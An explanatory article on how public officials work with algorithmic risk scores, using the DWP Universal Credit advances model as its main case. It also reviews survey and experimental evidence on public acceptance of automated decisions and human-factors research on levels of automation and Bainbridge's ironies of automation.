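# Human-automation teaming and trust in algorithmic decision-making in public administration

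## What it means for an official to work with an algorithm

In human-automation teaming, a person and a machine share a task. In public administration, the person is an official who handles individual people's cases, and the machine is usually a computer program that sorts or scores those cases. Governments use such programs in policing, welfare, criminal justice, healthcare, immigration and education. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) observed in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* that the programs mostly advise officials rather than replace them, especially when a decision has serious consequences for the person concerned. Researchers study how officials use the advice, whether officials and citizens trust it, and who is accountable for the result.

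### A claim from application to appeal

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people with a low income or no work. New claimants who cannot cover their bills until the first payment can ask for an advance of up to its estimated amount. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. It estimates that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million of that total. A program now scores requests before DWP pays them, and the ministry's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, sets out the steps.

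Suppose a claimant asks for an advance. The program takes in the details of her claim in real time and returns a risk score, a number calculated from data to estimate how likely a stated outcome is in one case. Here, the score is the probability that this request is fraudulent. It does not measure her honesty in general or her entitlement to Universal Credit.

The program then flags requests that score above a threshold, and staff review them, according to *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. This claimant's request scores above the threshold, so it goes to a benefits officer. The officer does not see the score, and DWP does not tell the officer that a model picked the case. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so the officer cannot infer much from receiving a case.

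The officer is a street-level bureaucrat, as officials who decide individual cases about members of the public, such as caseworkers and inspectors, are usually called. The officer first makes a finding on whether the request is genuine, based on all the relevant information, and then decides whether to approve or decline it. Sometimes the facts, law and rules allow only one outcome. When they allow more than one, the officer may choose between them, and this freedom is called discretion. Deciding whether to believe a document takes judgment but is not discretion in this sense, because the officer may not choose to treat a true statement as false.

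If the officer declines, the claimant gets no advance. She can make another request, and DWP decides her underlying claim to Universal Credit separately. DWP states that she can appeal "as standard", with no special process for cases the model picked. For decisions about entitlement to Universal Credit itself, the claimant must first ask DWP to look at the decision again (mandatory reconsideration) and can then appeal to a tribunal, according to Stevens in *DWP's Targeted Case Review*.

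This arrangement is a form of decision support, in which a system's output informs the official who makes the decision. The support is limited, because the output determines which cases reach the officer and tells the officer nothing more. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. DWP firmly states that the model makes no such decisions. Yet in the same record it compares the flagged requests with others that were "approved automatically", which are automated decisions under this definition. DWP has an official review a request before refusing it, but it makes some payments without that review.

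The blind referral also prevents the officer from following or rejecting the score. If the screen instead showed "high risk: decline", an officer who declined because of the message would be showing reliance, which means acting on a system's output. Reliance is conduct, whereas trust is an attitude towards the system, so an officer with forty cases left to clear might rely on a system without trusting it much. An officer who approved the request despite the message would be overriding the system, which means deciding to depart from its recommendation.

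### From flag to finding

In a much larger DWP programme, Targeted Case Review, agents have found most flagged claims to be in order. They check existing Universal Credit claims that DWP has identified as at risk of being incorrect. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains to claimants that this means DWP may be paying too much or too little, or there may be fraud. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* counts 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. Agents found something incorrect in 243,600 of them, or 21%.

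It is hard to establish whether the targeting beats chance. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) compared the 20% hit rate for 2024-25 with the 24% that DWP found when it tested a random sample of claims. DWP replied that the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the hit rate cannot show how well the targeting works.

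The evidence for the advances model is better, because DWP built a control group into it. DWP reported in its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), that the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The direct savings were modest, however. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, DWP agents rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. The model referred older claimants more often than those aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of older claimants were less often correct. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, though officers refused the flagged requests of both groups at an equivalent rate. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law that DWP had enough data to test.

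A flag can harm a claimant before any official has found anything wrong. In the advances scheme, the harm to an honest claimant is usually small, since the median delay was one day when an officer approved a flagged request. Other schemes have harmed people far more. Stevens reported in *Risky business* that DWP suspended payments to claimants it had flagged as a high fraud risk, leaving them without benefit for months. Claimants have no right of appeal against a suspension, so their only remedy is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the ministry acted lawfully.

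Some offices have treated a flag as an established finding. About 23,000 families wrongly lost child benefit because the British tax authority, HMRC, acted on data that falsely showed they had emigrated, as Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* reported in June 2026. Short of experienced staff, the authority had dropped a check against payroll tax records. People ran the scheme, and it failed at the point where they had to establish whether a flagged family had really emigrated.

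### Learned scores and written rules

To build a score, analysts collect past cases whose outcome the office already knows. They label each case with its outcome and describe it by a set of features, which for an advance are characteristics of the claim. A program then searches for the weights on those features that best reproduce the known outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, a baseline and the weighted features add up to a total, *z*, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose the baseline is −4 and two features of a new request add 1.5 and 0.5. Then *z* is −2 and the probability of fraud is about 0.12. If the model is well calibrated, about twelve in every hundred requests with that score will be fraudulent, but the officer cannot tell from the score whether this request is one of them.

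Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* describes DWP's model as predicting fraud "without being explicitly programmed by a human". That is true of the model's weights, but people still choose the past cases, the features, the threshold and the outcome to predict. The choice of outcome deserves some suspicion. In its fairness assessment, DWP counted a referral as correct if a human decision maker went on to refuse payment. If an officer wrongly refused an honest claimant, the referral would therefore still count as correct.

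A program that applies fixed legal rules does not need to learn from past cases. For example, if an advance cannot exceed the first estimated payment, a programmer writes that rule once and the program compares the two amounts. The result is the claimant's actual legal position, provided that the amounts are right and the programmer understood the law. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such programs hand-coded systems and cites the platforms that assess eligibility for benefits in Florida, Texas and California as examples. When those platforms failed, it was usually because someone had coded a rule wrongly.

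Hand-coded systems can be complex and unfair. Thousands of rules can interact in ways that no one can follow. Rystrøm and colleagues also imagine a rule that denies a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which looks neutral but might exclude women on maternity leave. Learned systems vary in how easily they can be inspected. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families in a Pennsylvania county from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, uses logistic regression, so an auditor can read its weights. Other learned models are hard even for experts to inspect. DWP withholds the architecture of its advances model, so outsiders cannot tell which kind it is.

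The contrast matters most to a claimant who wants to dispute the result. She can show that a rule-based program misapplied a rule or used a wrong fact, but she may have nothing to correct in a score of 12%. The details of her claim may all be accurate, and the score may be a sound estimate for claims like hers, even if she is honest.

Rules that people write to pick out suspicious claims are an awkward middle case, because they have no legal content and a claimant who matches one has not broken anything by doing so. DWP's *TCR Update* (2022), a board paper, shows that the ministry planned to use such "risk rules" to choose claims for Targeted Case Review. By November 2026 it was testing an AI model to make the selection, with staff still taking all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). An agent who opens a flagged claim might notice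 no difference. The month before, a minister had stated in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". Presumably DWP does not regard an officer's check on an advance as an investigation.

### How a public body differs from a firm

A ministry that turns down a claimant is in a different position from a bank that turns down a loan applicant, even though banks score people too and must also follow the law.

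A public body can legally compel people and organisations to act. When the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 was still a bill, the National Audit Office said one of its main measures would require banks to give DWP information that helps it verify a claimant's eligibility. DWP can also recover overpayments and seek to prosecute. A firm that suspects a customer of fraud has to go to the courts or the police for most of these things.

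A public body also needs legal authority for what it does, whereas a firm may usually drop a customer for any reason the law does not forbid. DWP must pay benefits on time, in full and in accordance with legislation, so an underpayment is as much a breach as an overpayment. Stevens notes that even when a review shows an award was wrong, DWP may revise the earlier decision only if a statute gives a ground for it. Claimants have won at tribunal against decisions that DWP had apparently made under a blanket policy of correcting everything retrospectively.

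Administrative law in most democracies obliges officials to give reasons for consequential decisions and to communicate them to the people affected, as Rystrøm and colleagues note. In *You reap what you code* (2023), the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that advises on benefits, explains that this means Universal Credit claimants need to know the rules, how DWP applied them, and how to challenge the result. Telling claimants that their claim resembled past fraudulent claims meets none of these needs. Practice may fall short even where people do the reviewing. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a Targeted Case Review and raised significant questions about how DWP can keep the process fair. Theirs was the first empirical study of the scheme, but 22 interviews cannot establish how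 common any problem is.

Finally, claimants cannot go elsewhere, because only DWP pays Universal Credit. An applicant refused by one bank can try another with a different model and threshold, but an error in DWP's score affects every claimant who shares the feature that caused it, and competition does not correct it.

### Why welcome the score and refuse the decision?

DWP once required every new claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it would pay an advance. It cannot ignore fraud, but it argues that checking everyone's circumstances again would be inefficient and would burden honest people. The score lets it check only a few requests. Yet DWP calls human decision-making the "ultimate safeguard", and it has kept that position while developing more models.

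It is odd that an office might welcome a score for choosing whom to check but refuse to let the system decide the case. If the score is good enough to subject someone to the delay and worry of a check, why is it not good enough to settle the case? And if officers must look at everything afresh, how much work has the score saved?

The simplest explanation for why offices refuse to let algorithms make decisions is that the scores are still too inaccurate, in which case the refusal should fade as prediction improves. People may also accept a machine that gathers and analyses information more readily than one that chooses and acts, which are the later steps in a well-known four-stage model of automation. Or the obstacle may be logical, because an estimate of what is likely does not determine what the office ought to do. Trust may matter, if officials and citizens judge a machine's errors by a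 different standard from a person's. Officials may be defending their discretion, either for their own sake or for the sake of claimants whose circumstances no dataset captures. The office may need someone who can answer for a decision, or someone to blame. The law may forbid or restrict decisions made without a person. Or the refusal may be partly in name only, with officers approving whatever the system recommends.

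## Which tasks officials and citizens say they would hand over

The puzzle depends on officials accepting a machine's analysis but refusing its decisions. Some officials say they do, but researchers have mostly asked them about AI in general or about tasks far from casework. To test this directly, researchers would describe one case to an official and ask separately whether a system may score the case and whether a system may decide it. They have come closer to that test with citizens, whose opinions matter because public bodies are accountable to them.

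### Officials' own accounts

For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 British policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector professionals between June and August 2025 about AI in local government, particularly in services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. Many said AI had saved them time or improved their work, but participants were much warier about using it for decisions. One ruled AI out "at the moment" for any decision affecting benefit payments or claims. Another did not "ever" want it to take over decisions that ought to involve people, because these need an "understanding of people's scenarios".

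The two answers rest on different objections. Someone who refuses "at the moment" might accept a better system, while someone who refuses for good thinks a person should make the decision, however well the system predicts. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common either view is, especially as Lyu and colleagues recruited through their own networks and their participants' contacts. They quote only the one person on benefit decisions.

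Participants also thought that AI assistance could do harm. One described a social worker who used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment and found that it "called out something completely different". The participant said that if she had not read the summary, the client might have got the wrong care plan, even though Copilot was not making the decision. A consultant who had designed an AI drafting tool reported that parents feared all the plans for their children would start to look the same. This objection to machine drafting applies even where an official signs every plan.

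Senior Australian officials disagreed about whether generative AI, which produces text and other content, suits policy work, but they consistently expected it to relieve staff of routine tasks rather than replace them. In *GenAI opportunities and risks for the Australian public service*, Dickinson, Hart and colleagues asked officials from 22 state, territory and federal agencies about using it for policy. One enthusiast said, "Why improve the candle when you could use a light bulb?", while others thought the technology fundamentally unsuitable. Agencies were mostly using it for administration that involved neither sensitive client data nor direct contact with the public.

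Many of these officials traced their agencies' caution to Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly raised debts against Australian welfare recipients. One interviewee blamed people for most of its failures. If that is right, Robodebt is a weak argument for simply adding a person to the process. The interviews concern policy work, so they are only indirect evidence about decisions in individual cases.

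Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed a larger and more representative sample of 690 local officials in the United States in October 2020. Their most detailed questions were about self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery, which averaged 3.14 and 2.96 on a five-point scale where they treat a higher score as more support. Officials who reported using AI were more favourable, including towards its use in facial recognition and planning for natural disasters. Those who worried about privacy or biased algorithms were less favourable. Using AI may have reassured people, or people who already liked it may have used it more, and these explanations cannot be separated with a single survey. The averages do not suggest that officials reject AI outright, but opinions about vehicles and surgery are a poor guide to how officials would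 want administrative decisions made, such as those on housing claims.

*AI adoption in public administration* reports an experiment on whether public managers would introduce AI for internal management and whether other staff would accept it. The researchers found that scepticism prevailed.

Nagtegaal (2021) compared simple and complex tasks. As Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) summarize the study in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, public employees thought human decisions fairer than fully automated ones for complex tasks that are hard to quantify. For simpler tasks, they thought automated decisions fairer. They rated a combination of person and algorithm in between, though not distinguishably from a person alone. An official might therefore be willing to let a program calculate a benefit award, and accept its result as final, but still want to decide whether two claimants live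 together as a couple.

### Tax returns and citizenship

Swedish citizens make much the same distinction. For *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?*, Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk ran a national postal and online survey in late 2024. They asked whether it was appropriate for computers to make decisions about tax declarations, citizenship and income support, which is means-tested municipal help for people who cannot otherwise support themselves. They also asked what would change if computers decided instead of civil servants. The 1,801 respondents were half of those approached. The table gives the percentages who agreed totally or to some extent.

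| Statement | Tax | Citizenship | Income support |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is appropriate for computers to decide | 77 | 25 | 29 |
| Decisions become more legally secure | 72 | 36 | 46 |
| Decisions become more impartial | 79 | 65 | 67 |
| People's situations get less consideration | 75 | 76 | 75 |
| Decisions become less transparent | 71 | 71 | 69 |

About three quarters of respondents accepted automated decisions for tax and about three quarters rejected them for citizenship, so most did not object to automation as such. They did not expect computers to be more attentive to personal circumstances in tax than in the other two fields. Presumably this mattered less to them in tax, since a Swedish tax return can be as simple as confirming figures that employers have already supplied. Most respondents expected computers to be more impartial even about citizenship, so suspicion of bias does not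 explain the refusals. Acceptance varied instead with expectations of legal security, which Sundberg and colleagues connect with consistent and predictable decisions.

They suggest that the gap also arises because nearly everyone has filed a tax return while few people have applied for citizenship, and because Swedes have relatively high trust in their tax agency. The word "computer" covers both programs that apply written rules and programs that have learned from past cases, so someone who is content for a computer to work out their tax has not necessarily agreed to let a risk score decide it.

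Citizenship decisions usually matter more to the applicant than tax decisions do, and they require more judgement from the official. High stakes alone do not seem to make people reject automation. In *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024) asked 4,501 people in Estonia, Germany and Sweden in 2021 about three hypothetical systems. Respondents in every country were more favourable to a system that scored the risk of harm to a child than to one that sorted job seekers for training and support. On a scale from 1 to 4, the national averages were between 2.79 and 2.90 for the child-welfare system and between 2.27 and 2.47 for the employment system.

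What happened after the score does not explain this well. A high child-welfare score triggered a home visit and an interview, so a social worker still had to find out what was going on in the family, whereas the job seeker's score fixed the kind of support. But in the policing scenario, a facial-recognition match led automatically to a stop, a search and questioning, and respondents still gave it averages of 2.67 to 2.83, even though they had been told that false matches were fairly common. These comparisons are rough, because Kaun and colleagues used different statements to measure opinion of each system, and only 15 to 17% of the people they approached took part.

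Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's review describes several other studies in which people preferred the machine outright. Araujo and colleagues (2020) found that people judged algorithmic decisions fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe, as in a decision to bring criminal charges. Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that students thought an algorithm fairer and less biased than a university admissions committee. Miller and Keiser (2021) found that Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer for traffic control after seeing a picture suggesting that their municipal police department had too few Black officers. People's preference therefore depends partly on which human the machine would replace. The consultant in the British interviews made the related point that an office can monitor a tool for bias, but "You can't see the bias in a human's head".

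### How much human involvement people want

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked Swiss respondents to choose the best way to make each of seven decisions, ranging from detecting fake news to releasing prisoners. Respondents had four options: AI alone, AI with a person who always checks and can intervene, a person with AI advice, or a person without AI. The two middle options cover the arrangements most offices use, which a yes-or-no question about automation would leave out. The researchers surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT.

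Averaged over the seven, the 2023 results fit the premise well. About 73% of answers allowed AI some part, but only 33% let it make the decision, and about four in five of those wanted a person to check it. The most popular choice, at 41%, was a person deciding with AI advice. But the share who wanted no AI at all, even for analysis, had risen from 18% to 26%, and it reached about 40% for the most consequential decisions, including prisoner release.

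The rise may have had causes other than ChatGPT, since Baumann and colleagues could only compare opinion before and after its launch. Most of their scenarios also involve decisions made mainly by private businesses, such as loans and insurance premiums, with prisoner release the clear public-sector exception.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, working at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, varied the human share by experiment. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each participant read about three public decisions: where police should search everyone for weapons, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. All three scenarios gave that participant the same one of four procedures:

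- A person analysed the material and decided.
- An algorithm assessed the risk or chance of success, and a person always did a separate analysis before deciding.
- An algorithm made the assessment, and the decision "will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", though a person sometimes did an analysis and kept the final say.
- The algorithm decided, and the official could not override it.

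Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, without learning how any case turned out. The algorithm with a full human analysis scored highest, at 5.20. The person alone scored 4.89, the algorithm with occasional human analysis 4.84, and the algorithm alone 4.64. All four averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not, on average, rate even full automation as unfair.

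Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found no statistically significant difference between the middle two scores, which matter most for the premise. Participants were about as satisfied with an official who usually followed the algorithm as with one who had no algorithm, even though the text told them plainly how little the first official did. A legislator who wants citizens to regard a procedure as fair might conclude that a largely formal human role is enough, but this result does not show whether such a role protects anyone.

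The sample was 63% male and recruited entirely online, and the averages differed only slightly, so the exact scores don't support strong conclusions.

### Accuracy, trust and control

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants how accurate they thought each procedure was, to see whether expected accuracy explained the fairness ratings. Participants expected the algorithm alone to be about as accurate as the person alone, and the combination with full human analysis to be the most accurate. When the researchers controlled for expected accuracy, most of the combination's fairness advantage over the person alone disappeared, but the fairness penalty for full automation stayed about the same size.

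This is some of the best evidence that part of the objection would remain even if the algorithm were better. Its weakness is that participants rated accuracy themselves, just after rating fairness, and may have adjusted one answer to match the other.

For *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,661 people in Germany about algorithms for predicting either burglaries or skin cancer. Some respondents saw versions that caught 5 to 15% of the burglaries or cancers, and others saw versions that caught 85 to 95%. The higher rate raised support by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Support was 0.11 to 0.17 higher among respondents with the most trust in the relevant institutions than among those with the least, other things being equal. Respondents who cared more about security or health were also more supportive.

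Citizens may still care about accuracy. Many respondents hurried through the introductory text, and nobody asked them to consider performance before giving their opinion. The percentage of burglaries caught is also hard to judge without the number of false alarms, since an algorithm that flagged every street would catch every burglary. The link with trust is a correlation, whereas Wenzelburger and colleagues assigned the performance figures at random.

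Kaun and colleagues found the opposite relationship in their three countries, where people with more trust in institutions tended to be less favourable to the automated systems. Part of the conflict may be statistical, because they compared people who agreed to the same extent that automation suited public administration. If trust makes people more likely to agree, that comparison removes some of trust's positive effect. People who trust their institutions may also see less reason to replace the officials in them. Either way, a ministry should not assume that public trust will carry over to its algorithms.

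Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found that the use of AI can make people feel they are losing control over government decisions, a concern that has little to do with accuracy. In their study, 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read about tax administration, welfare benefits and the assessment of risk in bail decisions. Some descriptions had people doing the work, while others had AI doing routine tasks and mentioned benefits such as greater efficiency. The favourable account of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the feeling of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The pattern was the same in all three fields, including tax, where Swedes were very willing to let a computer decide.

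Other participants read about the same benefits and one of three risks: government would come to depend on AI, people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could properly see how it reached them. Trust was lower among these participants than in the human version. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, and roughly two thirds or more of these participants wanted the state to use less AI. Greater accuracy alone would not remove any of the three risks, and the risk of dependence might grow as officials lost the skills to work without AI.

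Wuttke and colleagues suggest that support could fall in this way as the public learns more about AI in government. Their experiment shows that a warning lowers trust when people have just read it. It did not test a warning about comparable faults in human administration, such as ineffective appeals or officials who will not explain a refusal. That warning might also have lowered trust.

### From opinion to conduct

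What people tell a researcher may differ from what they do at work. Participants in the British interviews said that council staff used ChatGPT "secretly" and put internal case notes into it. One said that a council had well over a thousand users a month. Several of the Australian officials knew of colleagues who used unauthorised programs, often on personal devices to get round the restrictions. These employees mostly wanted help with their work, and they may still have believed that a person should decide. But an official who relies on a summary may hand over more of the decision than she intends, as the social worker's near miss shows.

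By contrast, American local officials were much more willing to support policies favourable to self-driving vehicles than to ride in one. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach looked for a similar gap, but their participants gave much the same answers about procedures for themselves as about procedures for the public. Citizens may not know what they have already accepted, since only 23% of the Swedish respondents were aware that computers make some public decisions.

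Hypothetical questions also leave out the time and money that human attention requires. A participant can prefer a full analysis by a police officer or caseworker without waiting or paying for it, but a claimant who has waited weeks for a payment might choose differently. Officials answering an interviewer likewise have no queue of cases and no manager asking about targets. An official can sincerely believe that a person should make every benefit decision and still, on a busy afternoon, approve a recommendation without opening the file. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to give people advice and record what they do with it.

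## Four stages of a task and how far each is automated

Psychologists and engineers studied how people use automated help decades before welfare offices had risk scores. Their subjects were mostly pilots, plant operators and students doing simplified versions of such jobs. Their research provides a way to describe how much of a task is automated, and some evidence about how well people handle the rest.

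### Stages and levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four kinds of work that a machine can take over:

- Information acquisition means gathering and filtering the facts.
- Information analysis means combining them into an assessment, such as a diagnosis or a risk score.
- Decision selection means choosing what to do.
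- Action implementation means doing it.

A designer can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A hospital could have a program make the whole diagnosis and a doctor choose the treatment, or have a doctor make the diagnosis and a program choose the treatment. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge a design mainly by how well people perform when working with it, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The system's reliability and the consequences of its decisions were secondary criteria.

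The best-known scale of levels is older. Sheridan and Verplank devised it in 1978 for people controlling undersea vehicles from a distance, and it mostly concerns choosing and acting. In short form:

1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
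7. It acts and then tells the person.
8. It acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts and tells the person only if its program calls for it.
10. It decides and acts without involving the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the biggest for an office, because up to level 5 an officer must act before anything happens to a claimant. From level 6 upwards, the machine's choice takes effect even if the officer is busy, off sick or not paying attention.

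A system's degree of automation is higher when the machine covers more stages or reaches a higher level in any of them. Some systems cannot be ranked against each other this way. Suppose one office calculates an elaborate risk score but leaves every decision to its officers, while another uses a crude checklist that recommends when to stop a payment. The first office automates more of the analysis and the second automates more of the decision selection, so neither is clearly more automated overall.

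### One flagged claim, three designs

Suppose a program flags an existing benefit claim as likely to be fraudulent. The ministry could build the next steps in at least three ways:

| Stage | Score only | Score with a recommended action | Automatic suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Program collects the claim data | Program collects the claim data | Program collects the claim data |
| Analysis | Program calculates the score | Program calculates the score | Program calculates the score |
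| Decision | Officer chooses (level 1) | Program suggests "suspend payment" (level 4) | Program chooses, then tells the officer (level 7) |
| Implementation | Officer enters the decision | Officer enters the decision | Program stops the payment |

All three designs could use the same statistical model with the same accuracy. Adding a recommendation to the score may add only one line of text to the officer's screen, but someone must then decide in advance which scores justify which action. The design is at level 5 if the officer can accept the recommendation with one click, and at level 6 if payment stops unless she objects by the end of the day.

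When a program suspends a benefit automatically, an officer still has to find out and decide whether the claimant is entitled to it. A ministry could therefore say truthfully that a person decides every claim, even though the program selects whose payments stop in the meantime.

DWP's advances model also combines several levels. The referral is automatic, the officer's decision on a flagged request is at level 1, and some other payments go out automatically. Assigning a single level to the whole system would therefore be misleading.

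### What happened in 18 experiments

One might expect more automation to improve people's work while the system functions and to leave them worse off when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this trade-off to a felled tree: the taller it is, the harder it falls. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch, which statistically combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

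Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her colleagues used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation, counting fully manual work as zero. They then ranked people's results with each version, giving the same rank to versions whose results did not differ significantly. They used the two rankings to calculate Kendall's tau, which is 1 if results always rise with automation, −1 if they always fall, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. They then averaged tau across the experiments.

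| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the system works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task at the same time | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the system breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the process one is responsible for. The averages together fit the expected trade-off, but the individual experiments varied a good deal. More automation made people worse at taking over in five of the nine experiments that tested this. The result for workload was on the edge of statistical significance, and in two experiments people reported much more work with more automation. Tau also measures only how consistently results change, not by how much, so an average of −0.34 could reflect either a half-second delay or a disaster.

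The most relevant finding for the puzzle about scores and decisions came from six experiments in which the more automated version helped to select the action as well as analyse information. The average tau in these experiments was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that people stay aware of a situation by choosing actions themselves, and lose track of it when a machine chooses for them. They advised designers who are worried that people may have to take over to keep those people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They did not think that any intermediate degree of automation was without drawbacks.

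This advice closely resembles what many offices already do with risk scores, but there is little evidence for a sharp boundary. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch was an author of both. The researchers also identified the boundary after seeing the overall results, while looking for anything that might explain the differences between experiments.

### Do experts show the same trade-off?

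Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and found little sign of the trade-off. More automation helped airline pilots, hindered military personnel routing drones, and made no difference to another military group or to air traffic controllers. But only the controllers had to take over after a breakdown, so the four experiments are weak evidence for or against the trade-off.

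*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a more realistic test with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room of a real plant. The crews worked through procedures manually or with one of three degrees of computer support, and had to deal with a pressure relief valve that failed to close. More automation had no detectable effect on their workload or on how well they handled the failure, and their situation awareness improved.

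Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve that failed was part of the plant, whereas the trade-off concerns what happens when the support system stops working or gives bad advice. A working program that helps people manage faults might well make them better at managing faults. They also objected that situation awareness was measured by having operators rate how important various readings were, which a well-trained operator might know without knowing what the readings currently showed. The study had no measure of routine performance, and with eight crews it might have missed a real effect. The operators reported more difficulty working with the system as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought this deserved more weight.

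In response, the two researchers pointed out that the stuck valve had also stopped the automated procedure, so the crews did lose its help. They reanalysed the results with data from two more scenarios, which gave them much more statistical power, and again found no significant effect on performance.

That largely answers the worry about the number of crews. The other objections are harder to answer and matter more to public offices, because nobody tested whether the crews would follow a wrong instruction. The trade-off therefore has reasonable support among novices doing simple tasks but remains unproven among experts doing complex ones, though the nuclear study doesn't show that experts are safe from it. An official can cite a plausible mechanism and two experiments to justify keeping recommendations off the screen, but can't claim that the trade-off is an established law of human performance.

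### Why monitoring is a difficult job

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people might do badly when a machine fails. She was writing about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but leave him the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

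Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. Operators also need to know how the process behaves, and she thought people learn this only by using that knowledge and seeing whether it works. The first people to supervise a new automated plant have usually run the old one by hand, so they already have this knowledge, but their successors will not. She concluded that the most reliable systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

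Bainbridge's most serious objection is that checking a computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for the operator. A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than he does, and then asks him to check those decisions. He cannot follow the computer's reasoning at its own speed, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If his judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why the company should trust it when he disagrees with the computer.

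Better prediction does not necessarily remove this problem. In a hypothetical office, a program gives wrong recommendations in 50 of 1,000 cases. Officers check carefully and catch 30 of them, so 20 wrong decisions reach claimants. The office then buys a better program that is wrong in only 20 cases, but the officers have learned to expect it to be right and catch none. Claimants receive as many wrong decisions as before, and the officers would probably not notice if the new program got worse. If they caught even five of the 20 errors, claimants would be better off than under the old program. An office that measures only its program's accuracy would not know which of these had happened.

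Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, American participants were about as satisfied with an official who usually followed the algorithm as with one who worked alone. This is uncomfortable for public bodies because an official kept on for public acceptance may still have a job that nobody could do well.

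### From control rooms to case files

An officer with a case file has some advantages over an operator in a control room. The file does not change while she reads it, and she can put it aside, call the claimant or ask a colleague. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The officer also has to act on every file, whereas the half-hour limit on attention applies to watching a display where almost nothing happens. An hourly file quota could remove much of this advantage.

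The failures also differ. In the nine experiments that tested people's ability to take over, the automation broke down completely and they had to do the task by hand. The nearest office equivalent is a computer outage, which everybody notices. Officials are more likely to face a wrong score or recommendation on a screen that looks normal. The closest measure in the meta-analysis is situation awareness, because Onnasch and her colleagues counted following incorrect advice, a form of automation bias, as a sign that people had lost it. But they combined such errors with tests of what people knew, and the average result was only just statistically significant. The clearest results in the meta-analysis are therefore about routine performance and complete breakdowns, which are not the main worry in casework.

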